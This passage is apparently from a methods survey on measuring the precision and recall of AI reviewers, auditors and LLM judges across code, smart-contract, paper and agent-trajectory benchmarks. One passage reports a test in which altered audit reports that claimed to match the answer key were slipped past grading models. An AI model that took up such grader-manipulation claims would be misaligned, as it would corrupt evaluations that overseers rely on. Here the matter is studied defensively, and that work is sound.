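| QuixBugs | 51.0% → 24.0% | 14.5% → 16.5% |

On average, the filter reversed more than half of the wrong rejections, and it raised the share of faulty programs accepted by no more than 2.5 percentage points for any model. But the filter used the benchmark's reference tests, and a team reviewing new code seldom has tests that good. The average increase in faulty programs accepted was largest on QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow.

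The trade-off can be much worse when agents check findings without running code. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) tested a group of agents that flagged 82 of 100 vulnerable code samples, but also 86 of 102 samples in which developers had fixed the vulnerability. A stricter voting rule reduced the share of fixed samples flagged to 35.3%, but recall fell to 37.7%. The rule removed true and false findings in almost the same proportion, so it barely improved precision.

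*Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) notes that few studies have systematically measured how well language models verify the findings of security scanners.

### Experts check an automated auditor

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used human experts to check an agent's findings. Their system, Auto Benchmark Audit, looks for ambiguous instructions, missing software, wrong reference answers and other faults in the tasks that researchers use to test AI models. It must cite the files that support each finding. The system reported major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks.

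Experts then reviewed three samples of findings:

| Sample | Findings | Fully confirmed | At least partly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major faults, from task files | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor faults, from task files | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major faults, with records of agents attempting the tasks | 25 | 92% | 96% |

Citing a file evidently doesn't guarantee that a finding is correct. If the 73% applied to all 14,024 major faults the system reported from task files, about 3,800 would not be fully confirmed. The higher figure in the last row suggests that seeing what happens when an agent attempts a task makes findings more reliable. But all 25 of those findings came from one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, while the other samples covered twelve benchmarks.

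The auditor also found most of the faults that people had identified independently. The maintainers of the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed fixes for 21 faults, and the auditor identified 14 of them fully and another three in part.

### Where checking fails

Many faults can't be checked by running code, such as a fault in a contract clause or a paper's claim that its results apply more widely than the evidence allows. Some faults in code are also hard to check mechanically. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* describes errors about whether two names in a program refer to the same memory. Checking this can require analyzing the whole program, and neither the paper's system nor a model judge could reliably detect these errors from short extracts.

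A checker can also repeat the proposer's mistake. To prevent this, Skepthical uses models from different companies, while OpenCodeReview uses the same model but gives it less information. Both approaches may help, but the checker is still not fully independent. Hossain and colleagues found that models from different companies share many of their errors. A model that sees less of the code may lack the information needed to correct the mistake.

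Finally, a checker can reject a real finding through faulty reasoning. Zheng and colleagues describe a program that reads a count from a file, reserves eight bytes of memory for each item, and then runs a loop once per item. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6 with the full source code, found the relevant lines. It rejected the finding because it reasoned that the amount of memory and the number of loop iterations came from the same count, so an overflow would affect both equally.

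The program multiplies the item count by eight only when it calculates how much memory to reserve. With a large enough count, that multiplication overflows and the program reserves no memory, but the loop still tries to write every item. Veritas confirmed the fault by running the program and observing a write just past a block of zero bytes. Failing to trigger the fault would not have proved it absent, because Veritas stops after a fixed number of attempts and might have missed the input that triggers it.

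## Measuring precision when the real faults are not all known

Published precision figures for AI reviewers range from under 10% to over 80%. Much of this range comes from how researchers decide that a finding is false, though some reviewers are also better than others. Some researchers compare findings with a reference list and count everything that doesn't match as false, including real faults that the list leaves out. Others have people check each finding. For the same repository audits, Paina and colleagues measured precision of under 9% with the first method and 85% with the second.

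### Errors in scientific papers

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers with 91 known errors. The errors came from withdrawal notices and from complaints on PubPeer, a site where readers comment on published research, and the papers' own authors had admitted every one. A finding counted as correct if it gave the listed location and GPT-4.1 judged that it described the same error. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a precision of 6.1% and a recall of 21.1%.

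The list includes only errors that were admitted, which makes it reliable but short, with an average of 1.1 errors per paper. Son and colleagues still treated it as complete because their case studies suggested that models were very unlikely to find real errors outside it.

Seven months later, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, had people judge the findings instead of comparing them with a list. In their checker, GPT-5 looks for objective mistakes in a paper, and a second GPT-5 call removes those it classifies as false. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper across 2,500 papers on AI. The researchers examined all 316 findings from 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

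If SPOT's papers contain close to that many mistakes, precision measured against SPOT's list had to be low. A reviewer that reported 4.7 mistakes per paper, all real and including every listed error, would have a precision of only 23%.

The scoring method explains only part of the gap. GPT-5 is newer than o3, and the checker filtered GPT-5's findings. SPOT also includes 27 duplicated figures, none of which o3 found. Bianchi and colleagues confirmed 263 mistakes but considered only 86 of them substantive. Many were minor, such as a reference to the wrong equation. They also examined only papers in which the checker had reported at least one substantive mistake, which may have made its precision look higher than it would be on an average paper.

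Checking findings by hand can't measure recall, because it doesn't reveal the errors the checker missed. Bianchi and colleagues therefore put 90 errors into copies of five of their own papers, six per copy. The checker found 60% of them, or 3.6 per copy on average. If it also made its usual 4.7 findings about the rest of the paper, 83% of them correct, then about 90% of all its findings would be correct, but only 43% would match the list of injected errors.

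SPOT's recall figures are out of date because *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models from early 2025. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 26 of SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers and reports that a single model call would have caught more than half of the errors. That test checked only whether a report contained the listed error, so it doesn't update SPOT's precision figures.

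### Wrong entries in the list

When a fault is missing from the answer key, researchers can also misread a reviewer's behaviour. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which models audited the trajectories of financial agents. When models reported a second real defect instead of the injected one, the researchers first thought the models preferred another reading of the same step. After the researchers added the second defect to the answer key and rescored the same responses, the penalty to precision disappeared.

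A benchmark's list of known faults can also include some that aren't real. EVMbench, a smart-contract benchmark, says that a user could cancel the same order twice and receive two refunds. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security company, points out that the first cancellation erases the order's owner, so the contract rejects the second. It judged four of the benchmark's high-severity entries invalid after reviewing only part of the list. A reviewer that correctly omits an invalid entry gets lower recall than one that reports it. OpenZeppelin is developing its own AI security tools, so it has an interest in how such benchmarks score them, but its objections cite specific code that others can check.

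Faults injected by a model have the same weakness. Nguyen and colleagues audited a sample of the errors a model had inserted into scientific papers and found 82.5% of them valid. If that share holds for the whole set, a reviewer that reported every valid error and nothing else would have a measured recall of about 82.5%. The pooled findings of their six models had a recall of 83.3%, so some of the findings counted as correct may have been about harmless changes.

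Pooling what several reviewers report can make a list of faults more complete. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, collects the flaws that different reviewers raise and has a model check each one against the paper. The model's input omits how many reviewers raised a flaw, so a flaw that only one reviewer noticed can still enter the list. But the researchers' own audit found that the model tended to accept doubtful flaws, especially generic ones. A list built this way may therefore be too long, and it still lacks any flaw that every reviewer missed.

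### Checking a sample of the unmatched findings

It usually takes less work to leave the list of known faults as it is and estimate how many unmatched findings are real. Suppose a reviewer makes 100 findings and 20 match the list. Someone draws 20 of the other 80 at random, checks them carefully, and finds that five are real. This suggests about a quarter of the 80, or 20, are real. Estimated precision is then 40% instead of 20%.

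With $m$ for the share of findings that match the list and $u$ for the share of sampled unmatched findings that prove real, the estimate is

$$\hat P = m + (1-m)\,u$$

A sample of 20 leaves considerable uncertainty. If five of the 20 findings are real, a standard method (the Wilson interval) gives a range of 11% to 47% for the true share, which puts precision between about 29% and 58%. If the person checked 40 findings and ten were real, the range for precision would narrow to about 31% to 52%.

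If the checker can't decide whether some findings are real, the precision estimate needs a separate range to account for them. If two of the 15 unconfirmed findings are undecided, precision is 40% if both are false and 48% if both are real. Leaving them out without saying so would hide this difference.

The sample corrects precision but not recall. If the list has 40 faults, the reviewer found half of them, plus about 20 real faults that aren't on it, but nobody knows how many unlisted faults it missed.

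### The GUITAR-Bench audit

*GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the data for such an estimate. It tested AI agents on 20 web applications containing 95 injected defects. Each agent saw only screenshots, could take up to 300 actions such as clicking and typing, and had to report anything that didn't work. In one application, for example, clicking a contact opened a conversation with the next person in the list.

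Across all the agents, 2.4% to 31.2% of reports matched an injected defect. For five agents, the researchers drew 20 unmatched reports each and checked them by replaying the agent's actions and reading the source code. The last two columns apply the formula above to their results:

| Agent | Reports matching an injected defect | Sampled unmatched reports that were real | Estimated precision | Range |
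|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 31.2% | 11 of 20 | 69% | 55–82% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Claude Code | 12.5% | 8 of 20 | 48% | 32–66% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, simple program | 10.0% | 1 of 20 | 15% | 11–31% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, simple program | 7.3% | 2 of 20 | 17% | 10–35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, simple program | 5.6% | 4 of 20 | 24% | 13–45% |

The correction adds 38 points to Opus's precision and about 5 to DeepSeek's in the simple program. An incomplete list therefore lowers some reviewers' precision more than others', and it may lower the best reviewers' precision most because they find more unlisted faults. It can also affect rankings. GLM has the lowest precision of the five against the list but the third-highest estimate after the correction, although the ranges for the last three agents overlap too much to rank them.

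These estimates are also rough because Wang and colleagues took half of each sample from open-source applications and half from AI-generated imitations of commercial ones. Of the ten Opus reports sampled from each group, three were real in the first and eight in the second. Opus's precision could therefore be anywhere from 52% to 86%, depending on which group most of its unmatched reports came from. The small sample adds further uncertainty.

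The researchers also tested whether high recall came simply from reporting more. Opus found 72.6% of the injected defects with 237 reports in Claude Code, and 42.1% with 383 reports in a simpler program, so over-reporting can't explain its higher recall in Claude Code. It could explain GLM's smaller gain. GLM's recall rose from 18.9% to 23.2% in Claude Code, but judging by its precision figures, its reports also increased from roughly 320 to more than 500.

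### Pairing each fault with a clean copy

Researchers can avoid checking unmatched findings by comparing how often a reviewer flags a faulty document with how often it flags the same document without the fault. Mohammadi did this with 400 runs of a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. The agent must identify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, and then refund the authorised amount or pass the case on. A script followed these steps correctly in 100 runs. A program then produced 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six fault types, each made by changing one thing in a correct run and replaying it.

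The paired difference is the share of faulty runs a judge flags minus the share of their clean copies it flags. A judge that can't tell them apart scores zero, however many faults it appears to catch. Mohammadi calculated it for the 251 faulty runs whose clean copies were among the 100:

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired difference | Precision if 5% of runs were faulty |
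|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 67% | 0 of 100 | +0.60 | 100% |
| 14B model, request and reply only | 61% | 33 of 100 | +0.16 | 9% |
| 14B model, checking every step | 86% | 0 of 100 | +0.83 | 100% |
| Majority of three such checks | 84% | 1 of 100 | +0.81 | 82% |
| 8B model, checking every step | 99% | 100 of 100 | −0.01 | 5% |

"14B" and "8B" mean 14 and 8 billion parameters. These are small models, and much stronger ones were available by the time of the study. The 100% figures are based on only 100 clean runs, so the true precision could be about 50%.

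Four of the fault types leave the agent's reply unchanged. For instance, the agent may refund the right amount without checking eligibility, then send the customer the same message as in the correct run. A judge that reads only the request and the reply gets identical text in both cases. It flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged their clean copies just as often, so the paired difference was zero for all four.

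The model's apparent recall came from flagging certain kinds of request. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 clean runs involving full-price refunds. When Mohammadi reran the model on newer software, its recall on the same four fault types fell to 20–26%, while the paired difference stayed at zero.

Subtracting the overall rates in the table would still overstate how well this judge detects faults. It flagged 61% of faulty runs and 33% of clean ones, a gap of 28 points, but comparing each faulty run with its own clean copy gives a gap of only 16. The overall gap is larger because more of the faults were in the kinds of case the judge tends to flag anyway, and only the paired comparison removes this effect.

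The 8B judge couldn't tell when a run had no fault. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one, and its F1 of 0.85 is about what flagging every run in this set would score. It could often locate a fault in a faulty run, though, and named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged.

A majority vote of three checks took almost three times as long as a single check and brought no measurable gain. The single check's main weakness was invented promises in the reply, such as a claim that the agent had also cancelled a subscription. It caught nine of the 50 runs with this fault, and the majority vote caught eight. In 32 of the majority vote's 42 misses, none of the three checks had flagged the run. Flagging a run whenever any check did would have raised recall on this fault to 36%, but would have cut precision from 82% to 70% if 5% of runs were faulty.

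### How clean is a clean copy?

The clean support-desk runs were built to contain no faults, so every flag on them was a false alarm. Few real documents are known to be free of faults. Yang and colleagues, for example, paired each vulnerable code change with a repaired version. Seven of the eight models made between 4% and 31% fewer findings on the repaired versions, and one made 11% more. The researchers don't treat the findings on the repaired versions as false alarms, since some may concern other real flaws.

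A scripted clean copy can also be tidier than real work. Mohammadi added a rule requiring the agent to follow the script's exact order. The rule caught all 50 faults of one type and raised no false alarms on the scripted clean runs. But when a model handled 60 requests, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original rules had passed. Many of the flagged runs repeated a step or skipped the eligibility check before passing the case on.

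The step-checking judge did worse on the model's runs too. It flagged four of the 47 runs that passed the rules, but had flagged none of the scripted clean runs. It flagged only six of the 13 runs that failed the rules. All 13 had stopped too early, a fault it caught in 44 of 50 scripted runs. A paired test shows whether a judge responds to a fault, but the rates it measures may not hold for faults that arise naturally.

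### The free-response curve

The tests so far give one detection rate and one false-alarm rate per reviewer. But a reviewer that attaches a confidence score to each finding can operate at many thresholds, and radiologists have a way to show the results for all of them at once.

An X-ray may show several tumours or none, and a radiologist may mark any number of suspicious spots. An ordinary false-alarm rate is hard to define here because there is no natural count of the healthy spots the radiologist could have marked. The free-response curve avoids this problem by counting false marks per image. The radiologist gives each mark a confidence rating, and the curve plots the share of real tumours marked against the average number of false marks per image at every confidence cutoff.

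The same works for findings in a document. Suppose a reviewer reads 20 contracts with 40 known faults in total:

| Minimum confidence | Known faults found | False findings | Detection | False findings per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16 | 4 | 40% | 0.2 |
| 70% | 26 | 20 | 65% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 32 | 80 | 80% | 4.0 |

A reader who accepts one false finding per contract gets a detection rate of 65%. Lowering the cutoff from 70% to 50% finds six more faults but adds 60 false findings. A second reviewer is better for this reader if its curve is higher at one false finding per contract, regardless of its F1. Longer documents usually produce more false findings, so the contracts should be similar in length, or the horizontal axis should show false findings per hundred pages.

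The horizontal axis should count only findings that are really false, so unlisted faults distort this curve as well. The sampling correction helps here. If 80 findings across 20 contracts don't match the list, and three quarters of a random sample of them prove false, the reviewer makes about three false findings per contract, rather than the uncorrected figure of four.

Few studies of AI reviewers publish enough data to draw the whole curve, but some give individual points. Yang and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 5.5 give two points: 74% detection at about 1.8 unmatched findings per change, and 82% at about 7.6 in Anthropic's security program.

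### Mistakes in matching

The rule for matching findings to the list also greatly affects the scores. In 68% of the misses that Yang and colleagues analyzed, the model reported something in a file that contained the vulnerability but explained it wrongly. Matching by location would have counted these as detections. It would even have credited the models in about three quarters of their reviews of repaired code, where the vulnerability no longer existed.

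Models that match findings by meaning usually agree well with people. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), the matching model agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings. On the other two, it rejected matches that the researchers accepted. Wang and colleagues report agreement on 58 of 60 decisions, slightly better than the agreement between their two human annotators.

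When few findings match known faults, measured precision can be far off even if the model judging the matches has high agreement. Suppose a reviewer makes 1,000 findings and 30 match known faults. If the model wrongly accepts 2.5% of the other 970, it adds 24 false matches and raises measured precision from 3% to 5.4%. Wrongly rejecting 2.5% of the true matches would remove less than one. A reviewer that makes more findings has more chances to get undeserved credit, so studies should report wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

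*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* tested EVMbench's matching model, which reads a whole audit report and decides whether it identifies a given vulnerability. The researchers altered reports so that they no longer identified the vulnerability. GPT-5 accepted 3 of 120 altered reports, and two newer models accepted one each. When the wrong reports began with a claim that their findings matched the answer key, GPT-5 accepted 4 of 120 and the newer models again accepted one each. All three models accepted every report that was still correct after slight changes.

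### Duplicates and averages

Suppose a reviewer makes 30 findings. Twenty of them report ten real faults twice each, and the other ten are false. Precision is 67% if every finding that matches a fault counts as correct, 33% if repeats count as false, and 50% if each pair of duplicates counts as one finding.

Studies use different rules to calculate precision. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested AI reviews on 30 documents with 150 injected errors. It credits each injected error once and counts every other finding as false, including duplicates and real errors that were already in the documents. *GUITAR-Bench* defines precision as the share of reports that match any injected defect. Opus's precision of 31.2% corresponds to about 74 of its 237 reports, but it found only 69 defects, so about five duplicates seem to have counted as correct. They raise Opus's precision only slightly,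 but the effect would be larger for a reviewer that repeats itself more.

The method of averaging can matter just as much. Suppose one document has a single finding, which is correct, and another has nine findings, one of them correct. Average precision per document is 56%, which describes a typical document, but a reader who checks all ten findings will find that only 20% are correct. *When Does a Second Model Help?* averages precision, recall and F1 separately over reviews, so its F1 figures can't be recalculated from its average precision and recall.

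### EVMbench and scoring by recall alone

Some benchmarks avoid these problems by not measuring precision. EVMbench, described in OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), gives agents points only for finding vulnerabilities on a list of 117 (120 in other accounts of the benchmark). Other findings don't affect the score, because OpenAI says it has no reliable way to tell whether they are false or are real vulnerabilities that human auditors missed.

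Scoring on recall alone is a reasonable response to an incomplete list, but extra guesses can raise the score and never lower it. One weakness OpenAI noticed was that agents stopped after finding one problem. The scoring gives developers a reason to correct that, but not to stop agents from reporting too many findings.

Nethermind's *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a validation step lowered the recall of the company's auditor on EVMbench by seven points and cut its findings from 3,230 to 798, or from about 81 to 20 per repository. The benchmark's score reflects only the drop in recall.

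Nethermind describes the reduction as a 75% cut in false positives, but it counted all the findings removed, not just false ones. Validation kept about 91% of the known vulnerabilities and 25% of all findings. If it also kept 91% of the real findings that aren't on the list of known vulnerabilities, precision rose about 3.7-fold. Precision can't exceed 100%, so it would have been at most 27% before validation. The assumption may be too generous, because unlisted faults could be less serious and harder to confirm.

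A benchmark with fuller lists of known faults would allow a better comparison. Nethermind points to SCABench, which includes all the findings from each audit contest instead of a selection. Nethermind acknowledges that even with SCABench, a valid finding that no contestant made would count as false.

### Figures for a sound evaluation

A filter can also improve a reviewer's precision by deleting many findings, so readers need to know what it deleted. Kwon (2026) argues in *We Fixed the Scorer First* that no review should be marked complete until someone has audited the dropped findings, and points out that OpenCodeReview's filter keeps no list or count of the comments it deletes. Checking a random sample of deleted findings would help estimate how many were real, just as checking a sample of unmatched findings helps estimate precision.

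Kwon's results show why the number of documents matters as well as the number of runs. One version of a code-review system found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs, and another found it in 14 of 24. The 24 runs covered only eight pieces of code, three times each, and repeated runs on the same code usually gave the same result. The difference between the versions looks significant only if the runs are treated as independent ($p = 0.017$). Treating each piece of code as one observation gives $p = 0.0625$.

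Repeated runs still show how much a reviewer's results vary. In four runs of GUITAR-Bench, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found between 15.8% and 27.4% of the defects, and GLM-5.3-Flash found between 18.9% and 31.6%. DeepSeek was ahead in the single run used in the main comparison, but GLM had the higher average over the four runs.

An evaluation that lets readers judge both the quality of the findings and the work of checking them would report:

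| Figure | Details to give with it |
|---|---|
| Findings per document | Document length, and the number left after merging duplicates |
| Recall on known faults | Where the list came from, and how many entries hold up when people check them |
| Precision against the list | The matching rule, how duplicates count, and whether the figure is an average over documents |
| Precision after checking a random sample of unmatched findings | Sample size, range, and the number of undecided findings |
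| False alarms on clean copies | The unit, and the paired difference for injected faults |
| Detection at several numbers of false findings per document | The confidence cutoffs used |
| Expected precision in ordinary use | The assumed share of faulty documents, such as 5% |
| Errors by the matching model | Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, checked by people |
| Findings removed by filters | The total, and how many in a random sample were real |
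| Uncertainty | The number of separate documents, and the variation between repeated runs |
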